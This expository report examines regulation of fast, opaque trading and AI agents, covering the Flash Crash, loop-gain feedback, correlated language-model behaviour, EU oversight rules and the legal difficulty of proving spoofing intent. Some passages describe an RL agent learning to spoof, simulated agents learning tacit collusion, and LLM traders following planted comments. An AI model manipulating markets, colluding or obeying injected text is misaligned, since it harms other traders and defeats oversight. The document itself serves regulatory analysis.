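# Regulatory instruments for opaque agents that act in milliseconds

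## Why speed and opacity make agents hard to regulate

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Trading algorithms, the most familiar kind, buy and sell shares, bonds and currencies on behalf of a bank, fund or trading firm, which is called their principal. Other agents bid for advertising space on web pages or adjust the output of solar farms and batteries. Newer agents use a large language model to do tasks such as writing code or answering customers.

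Most of these agents interact with others through a venue, a shared system that their actions must pass through, such as an exchange, a payment network or an online platform. The many agents in a venue, which usually have different owners and react to each other, form an agent population. Electronic markets have the longest record of rules for such populations, because regulators there have dealt with high-speed trading since about 2010.

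Rules for agents are hard to write for two separate reasons. Agents can act faster than any person can respond, and they are often opaque, meaning that people cannot tell why they acted as they did. A program that sells a share whenever its price drops below $50 is fast but completely transparent, and publishing its code would not give anyone more time to stop it. A language model that spends ten minutes on an investment memo is slow but opaque, and making it work more slowly would not explain the memo.

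### Speed

Trading shows the speed problem most clearly. An exchange matches buyers with sellers. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps unmatched orders in a list called the order book, with bids (offers to buy) on one side and asks (offers to sell) on the other. Suppose the lowest asks are 100 shares at $10.01 and 100 more at $10.03. A buyer who wants 200 shares at once pays $10.01 for the first hundred and $10.03 for the rest, and the next buyer faces a higher price still. Anyone with an order waiting in the book can cancel it. Much of the demand for speed arises because a firm that is slow to cancel an outdated order sells at the old price to somebody faster.

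A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to spot a fault and act on it. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, puts real-time human response at about one second, an optimistic estimate because it allows no time to consult anyone. He writes that trading algorithms receive, process and respond to information in microseconds (millionths of a second), and that exchanges execute hundreds of orders within one millisecond.

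Other fast systems fall in between. Advertising exchanges auction the space on a web page while the page loads. Inverters turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current, and they have to follow a wave that repeats every 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid.

| Event | Rough time |
| --- | --- |
| A trading algorithm responds to new information | Microseconds |
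| A grid inverter adjusts its output | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| An advertising exchange runs one auction | About 100 milliseconds |
| A person presses a button when a light comes on | About 250 milliseconds |
| A person notices a fault and intervenes | One second at the very best |
| A language-model agent completes one step | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes |

Some failures of fast systems last long enough for people to notice them. The Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered, lasted roughly 1,000 seconds, according to Johnson. A disturbance that begins and ends within half a second is over before people can notice it.

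Distance also delays a regulator's response. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so data about an order takes at least a millisecond to reach a regulator's server 300 kilometres from the exchange, and a command to stop takes at least another millisecond to travel back. On Johnson's figures, the exchange may have executed several hundred more orders by then. Trading firms place their servers close to the exchange to reduce the same delay. A control that has to work at this speed must run on the exchange's machines or the trading firm's.

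Language-model agents are much slower. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as running a loop in which they plan the next step, act on the environment with the available tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Each pass calls the model at least once, which usually takes seconds, too slow for much of trading. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market firms, gives the example of a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news, central-bank data and analysts' reports into a trading signal. Because of latency, the time between an event and the response to it, the models' output stays several steps away from any client or venue. Faster models take the signal and predict prices, execution algorithms decide how and when to trade, and automated limits check the result.

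This offers little comfort, because a slow agent can write, tune and direct fast code. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the European Union's securities regulator, lists code generation among the main uses of AI. In the UK, coding agents and office-productivity agents are the types that financial firms have deployed most widely, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Broadridge, which sells trading technology, described in A-Team Insight a layered design that it expects to prevail. Predictable, low-latency engines execute the trades, learning systems keep adjusting the engines' settings, and slower agentic AI helps traders configure, launch and supervise strategies. That is a vendor's forecast, but the division of labour is plausible. A language model could take ten minutes to write a program that then trades at microsecond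 speed for months. The model's slowness leaves time for somebody to review the program before it runs, but offers no protection once the program is live.

### Opacity

People lump together at least three reasons for not understanding an agent: secrecy, complexity and learned behaviour. They need different remedies.

Some agents are opaque because the people who know how they work keep it secret. Trading firms guard their strategies because a rival who could read them could trade against them. A regulator with legal powers can demand the documents, but this was easier when firms built their own software. Now the firm that runs an agent may not know how it works. According to DIGIT's account of the UK survey, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms class as highly material, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency of outside systems as a constraint on using them.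 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Financial Times reporting on the same survey, reports that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of their third-party systems and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. A regulator who orders such a firm to explain its agent may get little more than those assurances.

Complexity can make a system opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. Inspectors may be able to read every line of code and still not understand how the whole system behaves, especially when its behaviour depends on other firms' software and on the timing of messages between venues. Johnson shows half a second of trading in the shares of Suncor, an energy company. Price reports from several exchanges arrived late and in three bunches, and the price changed direction a few milliseconds after each bunch. He infers that algorithms receiving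 only the slower reports wrongly treated each bunch as a burst of activity and traded on it. The example covers one share on one afternoon, and the timing alone does not prove the cause. If he is right, though, someone could have reviewed each algorithm separately and found no fault in any of them.

Learned behaviour is the hardest of the three. The designers choose an objective and training data, but the training process produces the rule the agent follows, so there is no author who can explain it. FMSB accepts that with advanced techniques it may be impossible to trace an output back to particular inputs. One of its cases is a pricing tool that searches a dealer's e-mails, call notes and trading history and recommends a worse price for a client. If the client objects, the dealer may be unable to say what prompted the change. Another case concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program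 learns by trial and reward. An agent trained to trade on good terms might learn to get better terms by placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and in this case no human would have devised it. FMSB presents this as a conceptual possibility.

The complaint also comes up outside trading. In Finadium's *Evident*, which summarizes work by the research firm Evident, a bank executive says the struggle with agentic AI is understanding why agents act the way they do.

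A legal order can end secrecy, and time, money and better tools can reduce complexity, but none of these can produce a reason that a person can read if training left none. FMSB concludes that firms should put more effort into monitoring what models do, and into controls outside the AI that limit the damage. This conclusion is convenient for FMSB's members, who would bear the cost of any duty to explain their models, but the argument is still decent. People can check a price forecast a minute later without knowing how the model made it. Monitoring is less informative about rare events, because a thousand good days are little evidence of how an agent will behave in a panic unlike any it has encountered.

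### How far AI agents trade today

Agents, in the broad sense, took over much of trading long ago. FMSB notes that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. The open question in 2026 is whether firms let newer, more autonomous kinds of AI decide trades, and most of the evidence indicates that they do not.

Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She relied on the FMSB review, so her speech is not independent evidence. In discussions with FMSB, its members described market-facing AI mainly as a component of larger systems, where it forecasts prices or estimates how easily an asset will trade. They knew of no generative AI used directly in trading and no trading system that runs without human supervision.

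The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the survey behind the UK figures above, is based on detailed answers that 105 firms gave the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance. As DIGIT reported, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, or expected to in the coming year. The 2% figure can mislead, because another 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules. Many of those probably count as agents in the sense used here, since setting a rule in advance is not the same as having a person approve each action.

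ESMA's count is consistent with this. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, including experiments, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, the fastest kind. They classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. The sample is poorly suited to this purpose, because a third of the respondents had ten staff or fewer and only eight were in the Netherlands, where several of Europe's biggest high-speed trading firms have their headquarters.

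Large firms say much the same in public. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes growing use of AI in investment research and operations. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades and money transfers only after an adviser approves the transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders, whose own jobs are at stake, expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

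This picture may be incomplete and could soon be out of date. Firms have little incentive to reveal a trading method that works. In *FILS US 2026*, a preview of a conference in Boston, Barnes found that live use in core trading work "remains limited", but warned that panel discussions may show only the more conservative end of what firms are building. Crypto markets are further along, with bots already trading on the exchanges. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, quotes the head of the analytics company Nansen predicting that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. His company sells to that market, so the prediction should be treated with some caution. Breeden, who has no such interest, also thinks the position in mainstream markets "could change quickly".

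### Estimating the loss before anyone responds

A rough formula shows what a regulator has to work with:

*loss before a response ≈ number of agents × actions per second × loss per action × response time*

A faulty agent that performs 1,000 actions a second and loses $200 on each would lose $200,000 every second. An automatic control that stopped it in 5 milliseconds would limit the loss to five actions, or $1,000. A person who intervened in Johnson's one second would stop it only after it had lost $200,000, and if stopping it took ten seconds, the loss would be $2 million. A thousand such agents would lose $1 million in the same 5 milliseconds, so a large number of agents can undo the benefit of a quick stop.

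Response time runs from the first bad action until the actions stop, and includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting. Opacity lengthens it because someone who cannot tell whether an odd burst of orders is a fault or a clever strategy will hesitate. FMSB warns that less transparent AI could slow the detection and containment of problems.

Every regulatory instrument except record-keeping works on one or two of the terms.

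| Instrument | Term | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Actions per second | Slows the agent to a person's pace |
| Pre-action checks | Loss per action | Reject actions that are too large or badly priced |
| Rate limits and charges | Actions per second | Cap the activity or make it costly |
| Deliberate delays | Response time | Let others react before an action lands |
| Batched decisions | Actions per second | Handle actions in groups at set intervals |
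| Circuit breakers | Response time | Pause a whole venue automatically |
| Kill switches | Response time, number of agents | Stop one agent or one firm's agents |
| Identity requirements | Number of agents, response time | Show who runs how many agents, and whom to stop |
| Records | None during the event | Help people set the other controls afterwards |
| Testing | Number of agents, loss per action | Keeps some faulty agents out and exposes costly faults early |

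The formula assumes that agents act at a constant rate, and this is often wrong. A faulty agent may speed up, or it may run out of money and stop by itself.

The simple multiplication also assumes that losses are independent, so that the thousandth action loses as much as the first. But an agent that keeps buying uses up the cheapest asks in the order book and pays more each time. If each action adds just two cents to the loss on the next one, the total loss rises by 20 cents over 5 milliseconds. Over ten seconds and 10,000 actions, it rises by about $1 million, on top of the original $2 million. The multiplication is fairly safe for very quick responses, but it underestimates losses more as responses get slower. It is least reliable when other agents react to the first one's trades, because their losses then depend on each other as well.

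## How fast agents fail together

Agents can crash a market together even when each one works as its designers intended. Suppose a hundred funds each run an agent that sells some shares whenever the price falls, to limit the fund's losses. The rule is sensible for any one fund, but each sale lowers the price a little, which makes the other agents sell too.

Market makers, firms that earn money by continually offering to buy and sell, normally absorb this kind of selling. But they also have loss limits. When prices move too fast for them, they cancel their bids, so the next sale moves the price further.

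### Loop gain

A simple model shows when this feedback dies out. Let *g*, the loop gain, be the amount of new selling that each unit of selling provokes. One share sold at the start leads to *g* more, then *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

*1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)*

If *g* is 1 or more, there is no finite total, and selling continues until something outside the loop stops it.

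Suppose somebody sells 10,000 shares, the price falls one cent for every 1,000 shares sold, and the hundred agents together sell 600 shares for every cent it falls. The first sale lowers the price by ten cents and triggers sales of 6,000 shares, which trigger 3,600 more. The gain is 0.6, meaning each round of sales is 60% as large as the one before, so total sales are 10,000/(1 − 0.6) = 25,000 shares and the price falls 25 cents.

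Now suppose half the buyers had cancelled their bids beforehand, so the price falls one cent for every 500 shares sold. The agents follow the same rule as before, but the gain is now 1.2. The first 10,000 shares sold lead to sales of 12,000, then 14,400. After ten rounds the total is about 260,000 shares and the price has fallen by more than $5. If each round takes 5 milliseconds, the ten rounds take a twentieth of a second.

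Real loops do end, because sellers run out of shares or the low price attracts buyers, and *g* changes along the way. The model still shows why inspecting one firm at a time can miss the problem. Each of the hundred agents sells six shares for every cent the price falls, which adds 0.006 to the gain in the first case and 0.012 in the second, so a firm that tested its own agent alone would find almost no feedback. The firm also can't control how many bids others leave in the order book, and in this example the number of bids made the difference between a small dip and a crash.

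### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is the best-documented joint failure of trading agents. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it for months. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's final report at length and analyzes every trade in the market where the crash began.

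That market was for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

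High volume was a poor sign of plentiful buyers on this occasion, though a seller might reasonably have treated it as one. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts first, but they avoid holding large positions, so they soon resold them, often to each other. According to the regulators' final report, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling counted as volume, which allowed the program to sell faster.

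The loop-gain model illustrates the flaw in the program's design. If a contract the program sold changed hands five more times, it generated six trades, and the program would respond by selling 9% of six, or about half a contract. The gain would reach 1 if each contract changed hands about eleven times in all. Much of the day's volume had other causes, so this example does not estimate the actual gain that day.

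According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech about the SEC's investigation, total bids for E-mini contracts at all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and roughly 1,000 at the low point. Bids close to the current price had held steady for most of the day, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask stayed narrow even as prices fell rapidly, so anyone who relied on those two common measures would have thought the market was healthy.

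Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell during the crash. All the firms that acted as go-betweens, fast and slow, together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. Berman said that the SEC's data did not support the view that fast firms had started the wave of selling, but that in the share market they "did ride that wave down". In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers there, roughly in line with everybody else. The fast firms therefore look more like a normal part of the loop than its origin. That is more worrying for a regulator than misconduct would be, because a rule against abnormal behaviour would not have caught it.

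Analysts also disagree about whether the sell program's orders demanded immediate execution. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that none did, while Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half did. Kirilenko and colleagues report both views.

#### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's own software stopped trading in the E-mini. The first report by CFTC and SEC staff, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), explains the trigger. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. The software pauses the market if the latest price would set off a chain of these orders that would carry the price outside a fixed range, six index points either way for the E-mini.

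During the pause traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. After five seconds the exchange held an auction, like the one that opens each trading day, to set a single starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price stabilized and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

This fits the loop model well. For five seconds, other agents had no new trades to react to, while buyers could put bids back into an almost empty order book. The large seller still had about half of its 75,000 contracts to sell at 2:45, and it kept selling them while the price rose. The recovery therefore cannot have come from the end of the original selling, and the return of buyers is the more likely explanation.

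This is still only one case, and the price had fallen about 5% in five minutes, which might have attracted buyers without any pause. The software acts only when prices are about to become extreme, and extreme prices often reverse on their own. The exchange also used an auction to restart the market, so nobody can tell from this event whether the five-second pause or the auction helped more, or whether one second would have been enough. The software had paused the E-mini several times before, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, and comparing all those pauses would provide better evidence than this event alone.

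#### The second collapse

The pause applied to futures, but the worst prices of the day came afterwards, in individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the share market. Then the firms that normally buy shares when prices fall stopped buying.

SEC staff interviewed many of these firms, which had reached their limits on positions, losses and system capacity and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. They could not trade on faulty data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right. Each firm's decision to stop was prudent, but the firms stopped at different times and in different ways, so some agents kept selling into a market that others had already left.

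Procter & Gamble, a well-known maker of household goods, was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Nearly 500,000 of its shares changed hands during that minute. Its price then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman found it remarkable that the entire market could not produce $25 million to buy the shares at the 23% discount.

Other securities fell to a penny. Market makers had a duty to quote prices at all times, and some met it with stub quotes, bids so low that nobody expected to trade on them. When the real bids vanished, stop-loss orders had only stub quotes to trade against. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and many of the orders came from ordinary investors. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

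The staff at first suspected that differences between exchanges' rules had caused much of the damage. For example, a New York Stock Exchange rule slowed trading in a falling share while other exchanges carried on. The firms mostly denied this when asked. But no single trading pause covered a share everywhere it traded, and regulators began to close that gap within months.

### Crashes too short for people to notice

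The Flash Crash unfolded over minutes, and people were deeply involved in it. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for crashes and spikes too fast for people to take part in. They defined an ultrafast extreme event as a run of at least ten price moves in the same direction that changed a share's price by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011, roughly 14 per trading day across all the shares they examined, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

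In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting longer than about a second fitted a power law, in which doubling the size of an event makes it rarer by a constant factor. Price changes over longer periods usually follow this pattern too. As the researchers included shorter events, the fit broke down at about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes, the latter being roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below this range of durations people drop out and only machines compete.

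The proposed explanation for the change is crowding. In the model, each agent picks from a menu of strategies that respond to recent price moves. Very fast agents have to be simple, so the menu is short and many agents end up using the same strategy without coordinating. If 10,000 agents decide independently whether to buy or sell, the typical imbalance between buyers and sellers is about 100, the square root of 10,000. If they share a menu of 16 strategies, the model's formula gives an imbalance of 1,440 or more. A possible remedy is to add agents that trade against the popular strategies, which in the model would make the extreme events about ten times smaller.

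The timing is suggestive but doesn't identify the cause. Price records do not show who traded, and the researchers accepted that they might need that information to tell rival explanations apart.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) offers a much simpler rival explanation. It examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years, using nearly the same definition, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best bid and the best ask tended to widen before an event began, and the largest price jumps tended to follow only a small amount of trading. Most events came soon after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when the order book is thin. The researchers infer that traders cancel their orders, which leaves gaps between the prices in the book, and that an ordinary order to buy or sell then moves the price across one of these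 gaps. This explanation applies whether the traders are fast machines, slow machines or people.

The 2021 count also shows how much a single episode can distort these totals. On 28 January, during a scramble by traders who had bet against certain shares, there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines.

Henrichs and colleagues have the better evidence about what happens in the order book just before an event. But they also lacked full order records, so they could not see who cancelled or why. If many agents cancel within a few milliseconds because they all read the same signal, crowding also caused the gap in the order book. The two explanations differ on whether agents react to each other's trades during the event, and on that point the thin trading around most events supports Henrichs and colleagues' explanation.

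### Whether similar language models act alike

Crowding is easier to study in agents built on large language models, because researchers can put the same question to several models and compare the answers. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, five times each. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. All competent traders should respond to the gap, so the researchers subtracted that response and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

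This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large population and shared errors do not. If each model's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two models is ρ, then the variance of the average of *N* models is

*(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

The first term shrinks as models are added, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the part that does not shrink at 0.010. An unlimited number of such models would therefore cancel out their errors only about as well as two independent traders. If the result holds, requiring firms to buy from different suppliers would do little to reduce these shared errors. But seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs share models, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance levels (*p* of about 0.001) imply.

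The researchers also built a simulated market for one share, in which copies of a single model traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. When the models had sound information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the models followed instructions. It still gives a fair idea of how a false but convincing news story might affect agents that all read the same feed.

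Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested agents that had a strong reason to choose differently from one another. Eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Those on the less popular side gained a point and the rest lost one, much as a trader gains by leaving before the crowd. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the weaker agents, two or three had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points a round less. In these mixed groups, the correlation between Pro agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, while for the weaker model it was close to zero.

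When all eleven agents ran Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with about 0.25 for eleven people tossing coins. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number it could use to break the tie, which reduced the correlation in two of three mixed groups but did not restore the stronger model's advantage. The pilot used one pair of models and no more than three runs of each set-up, so the exact figures could easily change. Chong and colleagues cite a broader study by Ballestero and others, which paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself in games that rewarded different choices. The copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans.

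*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study with similar results, in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Agents can act alike without copying each other. A hundred agents that ignore each other but read the same headline in the same way will all sell at once. In the loop-gain model, this is a large first sale, and the price feedback causes further selling. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes Federal Reserve experiments that seem to point the other way, because such agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. But herding there means copying other people, which agents don't need to do to sell at the same time.

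How often this happens in real markets is unknown. The survey lists measures that could detect it, such as the correlation between different agents' positions, but found no study that had applied them to live trading by agents.

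## Human approval and rules about intent

Legislators wrote most trading law for people, and two of its familiar instruments depend on a human mind. Human approval works only if somebody is paying attention when the agent acts, so it is less effective when agents act in milliseconds. Rules against manipulation often require that somebody meant to mislead, which makes them less effective against behaviour that an agent has learned.

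### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The best-known oversight duty is in the European Union's AI Act and covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that consists of listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and certain regulated products and their safety components. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

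For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve individual decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. Two people can compare a pair of photographs in a minute or so, and the decision to act on a match can usually wait that long.

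The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, under new dates that legislators settled in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). Even then, it will not cover many fast agents. The stand-alone uses include employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). The Act's list does not include trading; its financial entries cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Safety components in electricity supply are listed, so the duty could reach some software that has to keep up with a grid's 20-millisecond cycle. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

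They also found a gap between the duties of the firm that supplies a system and those of the firm that uses it. The supplier must build in oversight measures or specify them. The user must appoint competent overseers, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to carry out the measures the supplier specified.

One criticism of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. This is a fair criticism for fast agents. A buyer may resell shares within a second, which makes the original sale hard to reverse, and stopping an agent between two offsetting trades can leave its owner more exposed than before. But the article also lets oversight vary with a system's autonomy and context, so a regulator could accept automatic limits supervised by people. Technical standards should eventually settle how much leeway firms have.

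### Five seconds to raise an alert

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the EU technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires both the trader in charge and a separate risk-control function to monitor a firm's algorithms in real time while they are sending orders. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and staff must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

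At $200,000 a second, the faulty agent in the earlier loss estimate would lose $1 million in those five seconds. If somebody stopped it one second after the alert, the total would be $1.2 million. An alert about one of the ultrafast crashes or spikes that Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted could have met the deadline and still arrived after the event was over.

The Flash Crash was slower, but a five-second alert would have had limited use there too. Fast firms began a burst of reselling at 2:45:13, and the exchange's software paused the market at 2:45:28. An alert five seconds into the burst would have left a trader about ten seconds to understand events that two regulators took months to reconstruct.

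The rule is better suited to slow faults. If an agent overpays by a cent a share all afternoon, a five-second delay makes no difference, and the alert could prevent most of the loss. The regulation also requires automatic checks on orders before they leave the firm. The alert is a useful backstop to those checks, but it doesn't protect a firm against a fast failure.

### Approving limits in advance

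It is impractical for people to approve every action at trading speed. If a person takes ten seconds to check an order, an agent that sends 1,000 orders a second would need 10,000 people checking at the same time.

Slowing the agent to one order every ten seconds would let one person keep up, but the agent would lose the speed that made it worth having. The job would also be monotonous. If one order in 100,000 is faulty, the checker would see a faulty one about every 278 hours, or once in seven weeks of full-time work. When the agent is opaque, the checker can judge an order only by the order itself. Breeden, speaking of finance in general, doubted that people could realistically supervise everything agents do.

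Requiring a person to approve each action still makes sense when the actions are rare, large and slow. UBS, for example, requires an adviser to approve each transaction an agent proposes, since a client's money transfer can wait for somebody to read it.

When an agent acts too fast for people to approve each action, they can approve limits instead. A manager might allow an agent to trade ten named shares, hold at most $2 million of them and lose at most $50,000 in a day. The manager can take a week to decide, because software then applies the limits at the agent's speed. The 2017 regulation already requires this kind of approval from someone designated by senior management, both before a firm deploys a trading algorithm and before any substantial update.

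In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, reached a similar position on trading agents built from neural networks. He wanted internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch. He also described a less dangerous arrangement, which he understood firms were already using. Researchers use deep learning to find trading signals, then put the signals into simpler and more predictable programs, which the managers who sign them off can read.

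An agent that keeps learning after deployment can change its behaviour without anyone installing an update, so the change may never trigger a new authorization. Approval of the agent's limits therefore lasts longer than approval of the agent itself, because a cap of $2 million still applies however much the agent has changed.

Limits do less to prevent harm from many funds acting alike, because a manager who approves one fund's limits cannot see the other funds' limits. The hundred funds in the loop-gain example all followed a sensible rule for cutting losses, and together they caused a crash. Hall also warned that similar stop-loss practices can make firms sell at the same time.

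### Spoofing and the proof of intent

Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares places bids for 50,000 at $9.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $10.02. The trader sells them the 1,000 shares and cancels the $9.99 bids, gaining two cents a share over the original bid, or $20 in total. A program can repeat this thousands of times a day.

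Each step looks ordinary by itself. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, to avoid trading at outdated prices. A spoofer differs from a market maker in their purpose when placing the order. Since 2010, US law has therefore defined spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough.

Prosecutors can prove this intent when a person designed the strategy. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted by a US jury under the 2010 law. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. That pattern is hard to explain innocently, but the stronger evidence came from the programmer who built the software, who testified that Coscia had asked for it to work "like a decoy".

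With a learning system there may be no such conversation. The programmer of FMSB's hypothetical agent, which discovers spoofing by trial and reward, could truthfully testify to having asked for good prices. The training log would record high scores for large bids followed by quick cancellations. The law does not recognize a state of mind in the agent, and no person would have intended to spoof.

Intent can still arise later. If a compliance officer spots the pattern and a manager leaves the agent running because it makes money, the manager knows what the orders are for. This discourages firms from looking for such patterns. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor must show that the firm suspected something and avoided checking. A firm's claim that it had no idea is also more believable when its agent is more opaque.

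### Agents that learn to collude or manipulate

The evidence that trading agents can find such strategies by themselves comes from simulations. Hall's speech summarizes *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, in which Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market with several "informed AI speculators". Each speculator is a reinforcement-learning program that receives some information about an asset's true value and chooses how much to trade in each round. Other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, which adds noise to the price. Each program's objective is to maximize its own profit, and the researchers did not instruct any of them to cooperate.

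If the speculators all trade heavily on what they know, the price soon reaches the true value and none of them makes much. They would all earn more by trading lightly, but each could earn even more by trading heavily while the others hold back. In some settings the programs still traded lightly and earned almost as much as a full cartel would.

How the programs did so depended on the noise. With little noise, they learned price-trigger strategies. They traded lightly as long as the price stayed near the level that light trading would produce. A larger move suggested that somebody had traded heavily, and it set off a spell of aggressive trading that hurt everyone. With a lot of noise, heavy trading could not be detected from the price, and the programs learned to be too cautious. A likely reason is that a heavy trade sometimes coincides with bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of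 how much heavy trading earns, and it seldom tries heavy trading again, so the estimate is never corrected.

This difference creates a problem for the law. A price trigger resembles a cartel that punishes members who break its agreement, while excessive caution is a mistake the programs happen to share. An investigator looking for punishment would find it only in the quiet market. Yet collusion in the simulation made prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

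Hall compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation can last when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each earns *c* per round by cooperating, *d* in the single round when it cheats, and *n* in every round afterwards, once cooperation has collapsed. If δ is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one, cooperation pays when

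*δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − n)*

With *c* = 10, *d* = 15 and *n* = 6, δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. For agents that meet every few milliseconds, the next round comes so soon that δ is practically 1. Speed therefore makes this kind of cooperation easier to sustain, provided the agents can detect cheating.

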